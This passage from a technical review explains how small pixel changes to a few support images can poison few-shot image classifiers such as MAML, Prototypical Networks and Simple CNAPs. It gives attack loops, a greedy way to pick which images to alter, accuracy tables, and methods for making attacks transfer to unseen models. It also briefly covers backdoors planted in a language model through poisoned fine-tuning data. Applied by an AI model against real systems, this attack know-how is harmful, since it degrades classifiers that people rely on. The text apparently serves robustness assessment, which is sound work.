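A shift of 12 makes the classifier mislabel one query, and a shift of 18 makes it mislabel four. When the prototype moves on to 9, the loss more than triples but accuracy improves, because every query is now closest to B, which gives the classifier the same accuracy as guessing. The attacker maximises the loss, but the assessor usually reports accuracy, and a higher loss does not always mean lower accuracy. An assessor who keeps only the support set from the final round may therefore miss an earlier one with lower accuracy. It would be sensible to record accuracy throughout the attack, using different images from those used for the reported result.

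The first row also shows why the attack uses only the sign of the gradient. On the clean support set, the classifier is so confident that the total loss changes by only about two millionths for each unit that A's prototype moves. A step proportional to this gradient would be too small to make progress. The sign still points towards B, and a step of fixed size moves in that direction however small the gradient is.

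The damage in this example depends on how far the feature moves, but ε limits only the change to the input, and a small ε can allow a large movement. Suppose a feature is a weighted sum of the 21,168 colour values in a miniImageNet photograph, with weights that are all 0.027 in size but vary in sign. If the attacker moves every value by 8/255 in the direction that helps the attack, the feature moves by 18, as in the example. Random noise of the same size would typically move it by about 0.12, because most of the changes would cancel out. Real extractors aren't simple sums, and some are much more sensitive than others. The same ε may therefore move features by very different amounts in two systems, which an assessor can check by measuring how far the altered images' feature vectors have moved.

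### Choosing which images to alter

The gradient determines how to alter the chosen images but not which ones to choose. There are 53,130 ways to pick five images out of 25, and 3,268,760 ways to pick ten. Trying every choice would mean running the full attack once for each.

Xu and colleagues choose greedily instead. The attacker tries altering each of the 25 images on its own and keeps the one that raises the loss most, then tries each of the other 24 in combination with it, and continues until k images are in hand. The number of attack runs on 25 images is:

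| Images altered (k) | Greedy search | Every combination |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | 49 | 300 |
| 5 | 115 | 53,130 |
| 10 | 205 | 3,268,760 |

If every run takes the full 100 rounds, the greedy search for k = 5 needs 11,500 adaptations, compared with 5.3 million for the exhaustive search. A direct attack on one class has only five candidates. Choosing two of them takes nine runs with the greedy search and ten with the exhaustive search, so there is little reason to use the greedy one.

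A greedy search can miss images that do little damage separately but a lot together. In the one-dimensional example, suppose the attacker can move a feature by at most 8. Altering any one of A's examples moves A's prototype to about 3.7, and the classifier still gets every query right. Altering two moves it to 6.3, past B's prototype, and accuracy falls to 2 out of 6. Someone who tested the images one by one and looked at accuracy would conclude that none of them mattered. Ranking by loss is safer because the loss rises a little after the first alteration, but a greedy search can still miss such pairs.

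Evidence from language models suggests that an attack's success can depend heavily on which examples are poisoned. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in an 8-billion-parameter model through its fine-tuning data. They changed only which examples they poisoned, keeping the model, the clean data, the trigger and the number of poisoned examples the same, and the backdoor's success rate ranged from 3% to 80%. Choosing the examples that scored highest individually did not reliably produce a strong set, because good examples may duplicate each other's effect and weak ones may complement each other. They therefore trained a model to predict the strength of whole sets, used it to rank millions of them, and tested a shortlist. This raised the success rate by an average of 30 percentage points over the best methods that score examples individually.

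A greedy search is better than individual scoring because it judges each new image alongside those already chosen. Few-shot adaptation also takes far less compute than fine-tuning a language model, so an assessor can run all 300 pairs at k = 2. This shows how close the greedy choice comes to the best pair before the assessor relies on greedy search at k = 5, where no such check is possible.

### The joint support attack and the swap attack

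Oldewage and colleagues also optimise the support set through the adaptation step, in a joint attack they call adversarial support poisoning. The attacker first adds random noise of up to ε to the images they control, then runs nearly the same loop as in the attack by Xu and colleagues. The attacker measures the loss on the seed query set instead of the clean support set, and alters a fixed fraction of the images without searching for the best ones to alter. Given the findings on language models, the results may understate the damage an attacker could do by choosing which images to alter.

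In attacks on Simple CNAPs, the main target, backpropagation adds up an altered image's effects on its class and on the feature extractor's settings. Computing these effects doesn't require second derivatives, because Simple CNAPs adapts through forward passes alone. But the extractor's settings change with the support set, so the attacker must process every image again in each round.

As a baseline, Oldewage and colleagues use a swap attack, which makes no attempt to account for how the system learns:

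1. Adapt the meta-learner to the clean support set, which gives a fixed classifier with parameters φ.
2. Run an ordinary evasion attack on the query images, altering each to raise the loss on that image alone.
3. Put the altered query images into the support set, with their correct labels, and let the meta-learner adapt again.

The swap attack differentiates F(x; φ) with respect to x, holding φ constant, while the joint attack differentiates F(x; f_θ(S′)) with respect to S′, holding the queries constant. How much computation the swap attack saves depends on the victim. Against a ten-step MAML, each round of the joint attack runs ten inner steps and backpropagates through all of them, while a round of the swap attack needs one forward pass and one backward pass. Against a Prototypical Network, the swap attack saves little, since both attacks mainly require a backward pass through the extractor.

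Evasion images can also do harm as training data. A photograph of a cat that fools the classifier into answering "dog" must have a feature vector close to those of dogs. If it is labelled "cat" and placed in the support set, it pulls the cat prototype toward the dogs' feature vectors. Yin and colleagues had already relied on this effect when they adapted MAML to one-step evasion images.

The swap attack does not coordinate its changes to different images. Suppose the features of cats lie midway between those of dogs and those of bicycles. The evasion attack may push one cat towards the dogs and another an equal distance towards the bicycles. Each image fools the original classifier, but the two shifts cancel when the features are averaged, so the cat prototype does not move. The joint attack computes its gradient from the loss after averaging, so it tends to move both images the same way.

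On this reasoning the joint attack should do more damage, and it does when the attacker has full access to the victim. But Oldewage and colleagues found it no better than the swap against a feature extractor other than the one it was computed on. *MetaPoison* describes a similar problem in ordinary training, where poisons computed with the exact gradient for one set of starting weights overfit to those weights.

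## How far accuracy falls when the attacker knows the model

When the attacker knows everything about a few-shot system, slightly altering 20% to 40% of the support images often reduces accuracy on photographs to about the level of guessing. Altering one image out of 25 lowers accuracy much less. Most of the evidence comes from two studies, Xu and colleagues' 2020 attack on MAML, SNAIL and Prototypical Networks, and Oldewage and colleagues' 2022 attack on Simple CNAPs. Both used networks that are small by current standards, so their figures may not hold for systems built today.

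### MAML with one to ten altered images

Xu and colleagues ran their untargeted attack on a MAML model with a four-layer convolutional classifier. They used 5-way 5-shot tasks from miniImageNet, with a limit of 8/255, and from Omniglot, with a limit of 0.3. They repeated the experiment with one, five and ten adaptation steps.

They also ran two baselines. In one, they added random noise within the same limit to randomly chosen support images, to check whether any disturbance of that size would do. The other was fine-tuning from random weights on clean images, which shows how well the system does without meta-training. The accuracies, in percent, were:

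| Support set | Mini, 1 step | Mini, 5 steps | Mini, 10 steps | Omniglot, 1 step | Omniglot, 5 steps | Omniglot, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 63.3 | 64.8 | 66.5 | 99.0 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| 1 image attacked | 48.2 | 55.6 | 56.6 | 96.2 | 99.2 | 99.3 |
| 2 images attacked | 42.6 | 44.6 | 51.2 | 93.3 | 96.9 | 96.6 |
| 5 images attacked | 25.6 | 33.0 | 40.6 | 77.8 | 82.2 | 80.9 |
| 10 images attacked | 16.2 | 20.4 | 22.8 | 61.4 | 63.8 | 62.4 |
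| 10 images with random noise | 62.2 | 64.1 | 65.4 | 98.1 | 98.9 | 99.0 |
| Clean, random starting weights | 23.4 | 23.4 | 27.5 | 46.6 | 52.6 | 54.4 |

(The paper's running text gives the clean accuracy for ten steps on miniImageNet as 65.2%, but its table has 66.5%.)

Random noise never lowered accuracy by more than 1.1 percentage points, even when added to ten images. With one adaptation step, attacking ten images lowered it by 47.1 points. MAML is therefore robust to random disturbances of this size, and the damage comes from how the attacker chooses the changes. The comparison doesn't show how much of the damage comes from the direction of the changes and how much from the choice of images, because the attack chose its images by greedy search, while the noise was added to random ones. Attacking randomly chosen images would have separated the two effects and shown an assessor what to expect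 from an attacker who can contribute a photograph but can't choose which one it replaces.

With one adaptation step, the first altered image lowered accuracy on miniImageNet by 15.1 points and the second by another 5.6. With ten steps, the first lowered it by 9.9 points. These are large drops from altering one image, which is 4% of the data. Xu and colleagues attribute them to the small number of examples and the short adaptation, which give each image more influence than it would have in ordinary training. Still, a classifier that scores 48% or 57% on a five-way task has learned something useful. An attacker who scatters images across the web and gets one into the support set would therefore probably weaken the classifier without making it useless.

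On Omniglot, one altered image made almost no difference after five or ten steps, although the limit on each pixel was nearly ten times as large. The clean system gets more than 99% of characters right, so most queries are probably far from the boundary between classes, and the attacker has to move that boundary a long way to cause errors. Five altered images lowered accuracy by about 20 points, and ten lowered it by about 37.

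Ten altered images on miniImageNet reduced the one-step system's accuracy to 16.2%, below the 20% expected from guessing. The five-step system scored about the same as guessing and the ten-step system slightly better, but both did worse than they would have from random starting weights. The attack therefore removed all of MAML's gain from meta-training. On Omniglot, it removed only part of the gain. Meta-training raises the one-step system's accuracy by 52.4 points, from 46.6% to 99.0%, and the attack removes 37.6 of those points, or 72%. Xu and colleagues nevertheless write as if ten altered images removed the whole gain in general.

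The miniImageNet figures apply only to tasks that MAML had learned fairly well. Clean accuracy varied a lot between tasks and was below 40% on some. Xu and colleagues considered it meaningless to attack a system that had already failed, so they kept only tasks with clean accuracy above 55%. This raised average clean accuracy from 58.8% to 63.3% with one step, from 62.6% to 64.8% with five, and from 63.1% to 66.5% with ten. The selection is reasonable for testing whether an attack can break a working classifier, but the results don't estimate accuracy over all the tasks a user might bring.

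The table can be compared loosely with the earlier experiment by Yin and colleagues, who placed ordinary one-step evasion images in MAML's support set. With ten of 25 images altered, their system's accuracy on miniImageNet fell by less than 5 points, while that of Xu and colleagues' systems fell by between 43 and 48. The experiments differ in other ways too, but the wide gap suggests that optimising through the adaptation step and choosing which images to alter make the attack far stronger.

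### Whether more adaptation steps make MAML more robust

Xu and colleagues report that MAML becomes more robust as the number of adaptation steps increases. On miniImageNet with five altered images, accuracy was 25.6% after one step, 33.0% after five and 40.6% after ten, and it rose in the same order at all the other attack budgets. Better clean accuracy can explain only a small part of this gain, since it rose by 3.2 points between one step and ten.

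The evidence from Omniglot on whether more steps protect the system is mixed. Going from one step to five raised the attacked accuracy by 2.4 to 4.4 points, depending on how many images were altered. Going from five to ten raised it by 0.1 points with one altered image and lowered it by 0.3, 1.3 and 1.4 points with two, five and ten. Xu and colleagues give no margins of error, and differences this small could be due to chance. With ten altered images, the attack lowered accuracy by 37.5 points in the ten-step system and 37.6 in the one-step system, so the extra steps gave no protection.

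The improvement could plausibly be real, because after the first step MAML computes each new step from its current errors on the support set. If an altered image has pushed the weights in a harmful direction, the clean images have a higher loss, and the next step partly corrects the mistake. In the one-weight example in the previous section, the attack raised the query loss by 0.055 when MAML took one step but by only 0.023 when it took two. This correction should weaken as the attacker controls more of the support set, which would fit the Omniglot results at ten images.

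But the extra steps may also have made the attack worse at finding harmful images. Xu and colleagues gave it 100 rounds in every case, although the gradient has to pass through ten steps in some cases and only one in others. A search that works well with one step may stop far from the worst support set with ten. To separate the two explanations, an assessor could give the attack more rounds and several random starting points. If accuracy after ten steps kept falling while accuracy after one step stayed the same, at least some of the apparent robustness would come from a weak search. Using the same tasks for each number of steps would also help, as Xu and colleagues don't state whether the tasks that passed their 55% threshold were the same.

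Even if the improvement is real, extra steps are a weak defence. With ten altered photographs, accuracy was 16.2% after one step and 22.8% after ten, which is still too low for practical use.

### Attacks on one class

To test their targeted attacks, Xu and colleagues chose one class, such as cats, and measured the share of its unaltered queries that the model still classified correctly. They let the attacker alter images from only one class at a time.

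When the attacker altered all five support images of cats (a direct attack), MAML recognised only about 10% of new cats, half the rate expected from guessing. Altering only images of another class, such as dogs (an influence attack), also made MAML worse at recognising cats, most noticeably when it took only one adaptation step. After five or ten steps, the direct attack did much more damage than the influence attack, especially when the attacker could alter several images.

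MAML is vulnerable to influence attacks because all classes share the same network weights. A gradient step computed partly from an altered dog image also changes the weights that process cats. In an influence attack, though, the support set still contains five clean, correctly labeled cat images. Their loss rises when the model starts to misclassify cats, so later steps can repair some of the damage. A direct attack on all five leaves no clean cat images for this correction, which probably explains why extra steps help less against it.

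The other two systems responded differently to targeted attacks. On Omniglot, both the direct and the influence attack worked easily on SNAIL, which can combine information from any item in the support set when it classifies a query. On Prototypical Networks, the direct attack did great damage but the influence attack had hardly any effect. Xu and colleagues say they saw similar results on miniImageNet. Untargeted attacks lowered the accuracy of both systems, more so as the budget grew.

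The geometry of Prototypical Networks explains this result. Altering dogs moves only the dog prototype. The cat prototype stays in the middle of the cats, and a cat changes its label only if the dog prototype comes closer to it than the cat prototype already is. Consider again the one-dimensional example in which class A has features 0, 1 and 2, with its prototype at 1, and class B has features 5, 6 and 7, with its prototype at 6. The attacker wants the model to misclassify A's three points and may change one example:

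- In a direct attack, the attacker moves one of A's examples up by a little more than 15. A's prototype rises by a third of that and passes 6, so all three of A's points are now closer to B's prototype.
- In an influence attack, the attacker moves one of B's examples down by a little more than 9. B's prototype falls just below 3, so A's point at 2 is now closer to B's prototype than to A's. The points at 0 and 1 keep their correct labels.

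Moving B's example further doesn't help the attacker. A's point at 1 coincides with A's prototype, so B's prototype can't be closer to it. B's prototype can be closer than A's to the point at 2 if it lies above 1, or to the point at 0 if it lies below 1, but not to both. An influence attack can therefore make the model misclassify at most one of A's three points, while a direct attack can make it misclassify all three.

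Much the same is true in many dimensions. The boundary between two prototypes lies halfway between them, at right angles to the line that joins them. If the dog prototype moves all the way to the cat prototype, the boundary cuts through the middle of the cats, and about half of them keep the correct label if their features are spread evenly around the prototype. The dog prototype has to cross most of the distance between the classes before any cats are labeled as dogs, and a limit on the pixel changes may keep it from getting that far.

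Someone who uses a Prototypical Network and mainly cares about recognising one class can therefore concentrate on checking the support images of that class. With MAML and SNAIL, an altered image anywhere in the support set can reduce accuracy on that class. Simple CNAPs also uses prototypes, but altered images of dogs can affect how well it recognises cats by changing the settings of its feature extractor. Oldewage and colleagues tested only untargeted attacks, so their results don't show how much protection Simple CNAPs gets from its prototypes.

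### Simple CNAPs on nine kinds of image

Oldewage and colleagues tested Simple CNAPs on Meta-Dataset, a benchmark of ten image collections whose tasks vary in the number of classes and examples. They also added MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The feature extractor was a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network. The version they attacked measured Euclidean distances to the prototypes instead of the Mahalanobis distances used in the original design, so altered images could not do harm by distorting the estimates of each class's spread.

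The attacker altered 20% of the images in every class, with ε = 0.05 (about 6 or 13 levels out of 255, on the two readings given earlier). The following accuracies are for query images that played no part in the attack, and all figures are percentages:

| Images | Clean | After joint attack | After swap attack | Relative drop, joint | Relative drop, swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 52.2 | 14.8 | 42.8 | 72 | 18 |
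| Aircraft | 78.5 | 7.2 | 65.3 | 91 | 17 |
| Birds | 71.4 | 8.9 | 50.6 | 88 | 29 |
| Quick Draw sketches | 74.1 | 41.3 | 57.7 | 44 | 22 |
| Flowers | 89.1 | 27.7 | 78.7 | 69 | 12 |
| MSCOCO, everyday objects | 44.1 | 10.8 | 29.2 | 76 | 34 |
| MNIST digits | 90.3 | 68.9 | 85.8 | 24 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 64.6 | 13.5 | 51.8 | 79 | 20 |
| CIFAR-100 | 53.5 | 7.7 | 25.0 | 86 | 53 |

Oldewage and colleagues also report accuracy on traffic signs (35.2% clean, 12.3% after the joint attack and 24.8% after the swap). These figures are not used here because the paper also lists traffic signs among the collections it excluded for having too few test images.

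The joint attack was stronger than the swap attack on all nine collections, removing an average of 70% of the clean accuracy compared with 23%. In proportion, the swap attack came closest on CIFAR-100, where it removed 53% of the accuracy and the joint attack removed 86%. On flowers, the swap attack lowered accuracy by only 10.4 points and the joint attack by 61.4. For an attacker with full access and a limited budget, the joint attack is worth the extra computation.

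That advantage shrinks when the attacker can alter more images by larger amounts. Oldewage and colleagues also tested attacks on CIFAR-100 with full knowledge of the model. With half the support set altered and ε = 0.3, accuracy fell from 54.5% to 3.6% under the joint attack and to 6.6% under the swap. With the whole support set altered, the figures were 3.2% and 4.9%. At ε = 1, a change that anyone would notice, the swap lowered accuracy slightly further than the joint attack, to 2.9% compared with 3.6%, though the margins of error overlap. When every image in a class is badly distorted, no good examples remain to average with the bad ones, so coordinating the changes adds little.

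Clean accuracy predicted robustness poorly. Simple CNAPs was about equally accurate on flowers and digits, at 89.1% and 90.3%, but the same attack reduced its accuracy to 27.7% on flowers and 68.9% on digits. Digits and sketches were the two most resistant collections, which is consistent with MAML's resistance on Omniglot's handwritten characters. Line drawings may be harder to poison because their classes differ in a few bold strokes, while photographs contain many faint textures that an attacker can exploit. Neither study tested this explanation. Robustness also did not depend simply on whether the system had seen similar images in meta-training. MNIST and CIFAR-100 were both new to it, but their relative drops were 24% and 86%.

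The claim that predictions become worse than chance also may not hold for every task in this benchmark, because chance accuracy depends on the number of classes, which varies between tasks. The 7.2% accuracy on aircraft is below chance in a task with 13 classes or fewer and above it in a task with 14 or more. On the seed queries used to compute the attack, accuracy on aircraft was 0.0%, which is below chance for any number of classes.

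The attack doesn't always find the worst support set. In a separate test on ImageNet, Oldewage and colleagues switched off the extractor's task-specific settings, which made the system work much like a Prototypical Network. The joint attack lowered accuracy from 54.1% to 16.0% with ε = 0.1, but only from 52.1% to 20.1% with ε = 0.3. An ideal attacker would do at least as much damage with the larger limit, because every change allowed at 0.1 is also allowed at 0.3. The margins of error on the attacked accuracies are only 0.4 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The step size grows with ε, and the larger steps may have made the search too coarse.

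### Why these results do not rank the algorithms

With 20% of the support images altered, one-step MAML lost 60% of its accuracy on miniImageNet in Xu and colleagues' study, and Simple CNAPs lost 72% on ImageNet in Oldewage and colleagues' study. These figures don't show that MAML is the more robust algorithm, because the attacks and test conditions differed. Xu and colleagues' attacker could choose the most damaging images to alter, while Oldewage and colleagues' attacker had to alter a fixed share of each class. The networks, pixel limits and support sets differed too, and only the MAML figure excludes tasks that the system had learned poorly.

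The relative drop also makes MAML look more robust here, because chance accuracy is higher in its five-way tasks than in many of the Meta-Dataset tasks. If MAML's accuracy fell from 63.3% to chance, which is 20%, the relative drop would be 68%, less than the 72% for Simple CNAPs.

A comparison can also reflect how easy each system is to attack with gradients, not only how easily poisoned examples mislead it. *Advances in Meta-Learning, Robustness, and Second-Order Optimisation in Deep Learning*, a University of Cambridge thesis that describes the joint attack, notes that such attacks are especially easy to compute for amortised meta-learners whose adaptation is differentiable. In these systems, such as Simple CNAPs, a network produces the settings for a new task in a single forward pass. Attacking MAML, by contrast, requires second derivatives through a series of updates. If the same number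 of rounds gets closer to the worst case for Simple CNAPs than for MAML, MAML will look more robust than it is.

The fairest comparison available is Xu and colleagues' test of MAML, SNAIL and Prototypical Networks on Omniglot, with the same type of task and the same limits. All three failed under untargeted attack. They differed clearly only under influence attacks, and the design of Prototypical Networks offers a convincing explanation. But the three systems used different networks, so a modest difference in accuracy under untargeted attack could come from the feature extractor rather than the way the system adapts. Oldewage and colleagues also attacked MAML, Prototypical Networks and the original CNAPs, and mention "similar outcomes" without giving figures. Their 2021 workshop version also reports large losses in accuracy for a variety of few-shot algorithms.

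The type of image seems to affect the loss of accuracy at least as much as the algorithm does. The relative drop for Simple CNAPs ranged from 24% on digits to 91% on aircraft. For MAML with five altered images, it was 18% to 21% on Omniglot and 39% to 60% on miniImageNet. Neither study establishes a difference of that size between two algorithms under untargeted attack. To learn how a skin-lesion classifier would fare, an assessor should therefore attack it on skin lesions, because a result on digits or even ordinary photographs could be badly misleading.

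### Larger feature extractors

Many few-shot classifiers now use large pre-trained feature extractors instead of small meta-trained networks. Wang and colleagues tested two of these extractors in 2024: OpenAI's CLIP, trained on 400 million image-caption pairs, and Meta's DINOv2, trained on 142 million images. They paired each with either a Prototypical Network or a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on the support images' feature vectors. The tasks ranged from 5-way 5-shot to 15-way 15-shot.

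The attack used feature collision. For each test image, the attacker found the wrong class with the closest prototype and altered some of that class's support images until their feature vectors resembled the test image's. In a stronger version, the attacker poisoned every class and also corrupted examples of the correct class so that they no longer supported the right answer. Both classifiers tolerated only a few poisoned images. Fine-tuning the whole extractor, or replacing the linear probe with a small neural network, gave similar accuracy under attack to the linear probe.

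Large-scale pre-training therefore doesn't make a few-shot classifier safe from poisoning. But these results can't be compared with those for MAML or Simple CNAPs. Wang and colleagues' attacker knew each test image, built a separate poisoned set for it and could change the support images without limit. Their study measured how easily an attacker can make the system misclassify a known image, while the two older studies measured how well one set of barely altered support images generalises to images the attacker has never seen.

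Newer methods for adapting CLIP also use the names of the classes. CLIP can turn a name such as "Great Dane" into a vector in the same space as its image vectors. One of these methods, LP++, gives class c the score

S_c = f · (w_c + α_c t_c)

where f is the query's feature vector, w_c is a set of weights learned from the support images, t_c is the vector for the class name, and α_c controls how much the name counts. A poisoner who can alter only the support images can't change t_c, so the name may act as an anchor. However, LP++ also learns α_c from the support set, and an attacker might be able to reduce the weight given to the name.

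It is still unclear how well this anchor holds. In October 2025, Lai and colleagues described the robustness of such methods against poisoning as unexplored. They demonstrated an attack that changed a single prediction, from a Great Dane to a long-horned beetle, by directly editing the feature vectors of six support examples. A real attacker would have to find images that produce those vectors. Until someone runs the joint attack on these systems with a realistic limit on pixel changes, their high clean accuracy is weak evidence of safety, as it was for Simple CNAPs on the flower tasks.

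## Whether the attack works on a model the attacker has not seen

The accuracies in the previous section apply only when the attacker has a copy of the victim's system. An outsider usually has to compute the attack on a surrogate model, and it may not work on the target. Evasion attacks computed this way often do work. In *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026), altered images computed on three public versions of CLIP had an average success rate of 81.4% against leading models that process both images and text. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) reports that transferability is generally high in the literature and that it matters for poisoning too. But in the few experiments on poisoned support sets, the attacks have transferred much less well.

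### Same learner, different feature extractor

Oldewage and colleagues changed only the learner's feature extractor between the surrogate and the targets. They made the poisoned support sets on Simple CNAPs with a ResNet-18 (extractor A) and its task-specific settings, then gave them to two targets. The first used extractor A with those settings switched off, and the second used extractor B, another ResNet-18 without the settings, trained on the same data under similar conditions. Few outsiders would have such a close substitute for their target, so in this respect the test favours the attacker.

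The accuracies on CIFAR-100, in percent, were:

| Images altered | ε | A, settings off: clean | Joint | Swap | B: clean | Joint | Swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.0 | 48.7 | 4.7 | 3.9 | 38.6 | 4.9 | 4.6 |
| All | 0.3 | 50.2 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 39.1 | 10.2 | 9.0 |
| Half | 0.3 | 50.5 | 32.7 | 28.2 | 40.1 | 28.9 | 29.9 |

When the attacker altered every image, both attacks ruined accuracy on both targets. Altering half the images still ruined accuracy on the surrogate, where the joint attack cut it from 54.5% to 3.6%, a relative drop of 93%. On extractor B, the same attack cut accuracy only from 40.1% to 28.9%, a relative drop of 28%. The swap attack, which ignores how the system learns, reduced it to 29.9%. The two results are within the margins of error, so the joint attack's extra computation gave no measurable benefit.

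A one-dimensional Prototypical Network shows why the unaltered half might matter so much. Suppose class A's features all lie at 1 and class B's at 6, and the attacker can move an altered example of A to 13 on the surrogate. If half of A's examples are altered, A's prototype moves to 7, past B's, and the surrogate labels every real example of A as B. Suppose the same altered examples move only half as far on the target, to 7. The attack still works if all of A's examples are altered, because A's prototype is then at 7. If only half are altered, A's prototype is at 4, which is closer to A's real examples than B's prototype is, so the target classifies them correctly.

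The task-specific settings may explain part of the gap. Extractor A has the same underlying weights in the surrogate and in the first target, yet switching off the settings raised accuracy under the joint attack from 3.6% to 32.7%. An attack on the surrogate can do its damage by distorting these settings, and a target without them is immune to that. This can't be the whole explanation, because Oldewage and colleagues also ran a test on ImageNet with a surrogate that had no such settings, and the joint attack transferred poorly there too:

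| Model | ε | Clean | Joint | Swap | Joint, started from evasion images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate (A, settings off) | 0.1 | 54.1 | 16.0 | 50.9 | 16.1 |
| A, settings on | 0.1 | 58.1 | 46.2 | 41.1 | 48.5 |
| B | 0.1 | 45.7 | 41.8 | 35.7 | 43.1 |
| Surrogate (A, settings off) | 0.3 | 52.1 | 20.1 | 46.3 | 22.0 |
| A, settings on | 0.3 | 55.8 | 31.5 | 28.7 | 35.2 |
| B | 0.3 | 43.6 | 36.1 | 32.2 | 36.4 |

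(The paper doesn't give the share of images altered in this test.)

On extractor B, the joint attack removed 9% of the clean accuracy with the smaller limit and 17% with the larger one, while the swap attack removed 22% and 26%. On ImageNet, the joint attack transferred worse than the swap by more than the margins of error, on both targets and at both limits. The paper's summary says only that the joint attack transfers no better than the swap.

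The swap attack also did more harm to the unseen models than to the surrogate, where it lowered accuracy by less than 6 points. Oldewage and colleagues don't explain why. An assessor who tried the swap attack only on the surrogate would have dismissed it, even though it transferred best.

### Overfitting or mismatch

Oldewage and colleagues considered two explanations for the poor transfer and tried four remedies. The attack might overfit by relying on details of the surrogate or of the particular support set. Or the two models might be mismatched, because different extractors arrange the same images differently, which leads to different boundaries between classes.

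To bring the surrogate's decision boundaries closer to the target's, the attacker has the target classify the support images and gives the surrogate those predictions in place of the true labels before computing the attack. This requires some access to the target's predictions, but not to its weights.

The other three remedies mainly address overfitting:

- **Starting from evasion images.** The attacker spends half the rounds on an ordinary evasion attack and the other half on the joint attack, in case the evasion images lie near a solution that transfers better.
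- **Shuffling.** The attacker keeps changing which clean images accompany the poisoned ones, so that the attack can't depend on a particular set of companions.
- **Dropout.** The attacker randomly disables or perturbs some of the surrogate's task-specific settings in each round, so that the attack can't depend on their exact values.

Starting from evasion images didn't help. As the ImageNet results show, it left the targets slightly more accurate than the ordinary joint attack did in all four comparisons. The results of the other remedies on CIFAR-100, with extractor B as the target and ε = 0.3, were:

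| Remedy | Clean | Joint | Swap | Relative drop, joint | Relative drop, swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1 | 28.9 | 29.9 | 28 | 25 |
| Relabelling | 43.9 | 19.2 | 21.4 | 56 | 51 |
| Shuffling, half altered | 41.3 | 30.0 | 31.0 | 27 | 25 |
| Shuffling, 20% altered | 55.1 | 51.7 | 48.4 | 6 | 12 |
| Dropout, whole blocks | 42.3 | 29.7 | 31.5 | 30 | 26 |
| Dropout, single layers | 38.3 | 26.5 | 30.5 | 31 | 20 |
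| Dropout, Gaussian noise | 39.0 | 27.1 | 29.9 | 31 | 23 |

Only relabelling made a large difference. It doubled the relative drop from both attacks, which suggests that mismatch is a substantial part of the problem. Dropout strengthened the joint attack by at most 3 percentage points, less than the variation in clean accuracy between runs.

On unseen models, neither the joint attack nor the swap attack is reliably better than the other. Oldewage and colleagues say that the joint attack was never significantly better, but their figures don't quite support this. With relabelling and with two of the three kinds of dropout, the joint attack is ahead by 2 to 4 points and the 95% margins of error do not overlap. These leads are small, and the swap attack has leads of similar size on ImageNet and in the shuffling test with 20% of the images altered.

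The failed remedies do not rule out overfitting either, because the dropout affected only the task-specific settings, at rates of 2% or less, and the attacker still had a single surrogate. In research on larger training sets, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, computed poisons on 18 surrogates at once, with six network designs, and randomly switched off 20% to 30% of the units in each. To make a classifier mistake one particular photograph of a frog for a ship, their attacker altered 5 of the classifier's 500 training images.

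Zhu and colleagues also placed the poisoned ships around the frog in feature space. If a linear classifier labels all the poisoned ships "ship", it must give the same label to every point between them, so the frog only needs to fall somewhere inside. Feature collision would need each poisoned ship to match the frog's feature vector, and such a match is unlikely to hold on a different feature extractor. The attack succeeded about half the time on network designs that were not among the surrogates.

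*Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) reports that this method stops improving once the frog is just inside the surrounded region, where a slightly different feature extractor can put it outside again. Aiming to put the frog at the centre instead raised the success rate by a further 7% on average and made the attack about 11 times faster.

Much of this success seems to depend on the number of surrogates. When Schwarzschild and colleagues computed the *Bullseye Polytope* attack on one network, with a limit of 8/255, it succeeded 85% of the time against that network and 8.5% of the time against two others. On a second dataset, the rates were 100% and 10.5%.

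*Does Few-shot Learning Suffer from Backdoor Attacks?* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2024) provides the closest evidence for few-shot learning. The attacker alters the whole support set so that the classifier later gives a chosen label to any image with a small trigger pattern. Support sets computed on one feature extractor succeeded about 20% of the time on others. Clean classifiers already gave the attacker's label to about 20% of the triggered images in these five-way tasks, so the attack effectively did not transfer. Support sets computed on several extractors together succeeded more than 40% of the time.

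The obvious next test is therefore an attack computed jointly on several extractors, which Oldewage and colleagues did not try. It might gain less than the attacks on single images did, because an untargeted attack has to move whole classes on the unseen model, while Zhu and colleagues needed to capture only one known point.

### How much protection weak transfer gives

Oldewage and colleagues conclude that the joint attack transfers too poorly for attackers to use in practice. A relative drop of 28% may seem too large for that conclusion. A classifier whose accuracy falls from 40% to 29% is much less useful, and in a medical setting a much smaller drop could matter.

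However, to cause that drop the attacker had to alter half the support set, with changes that would be easy to see in a photograph. The shuffling test with 20% of the images altered is closer to what an outsider might manage, though the changes were just as large. In that test, the joint attack lowered the unseen model's accuracy by 3.4 points and the swap attack lowered it by 6.7. In the white-box test on the same kind of images, much smaller changes to 20% of them removed 86% of the accuracy. The conclusion seems about right for an attacker who has one surrogate and no access to the target.

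It is less convincing for an attacker who can query the target, since relabelling doubled the damage. It also depends on attackers rarely knowing how the target works inside, which is less true than it used to be.

### When the extractor is public

The target in these experiments was a network that its developers had meta-trained themselves. When a user instead builds on a public extractor such as CLIP or DINOv2, an attacker can download it too. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018) justified its white-box attack by noting that developers often reuse well-known networks as feature extractors. In two recent papers on evasion, *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) and *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026), the attacker also has the public extractor but doesn't know what the victim will use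 it for.

If the victim builds a Prototypical Network on a public feature extractor, almost nothing about the model is secret, because the rest of the system only averages each class's features and measures distances to those averages. The attacker still has to guess which extractor the victim chose, but only a few are popular, and one poisoned set could be optimised for several of them.

Liu and colleagues tested an attacker who had the victim's CLIP extractor. The backdoor worked on 81.8% to 99.9% of triggered images across four versions of CLIP, while accuracy on ordinary images stayed between 86.6% and 95.9%. But the attacker altered every support image, which few outsiders could do.

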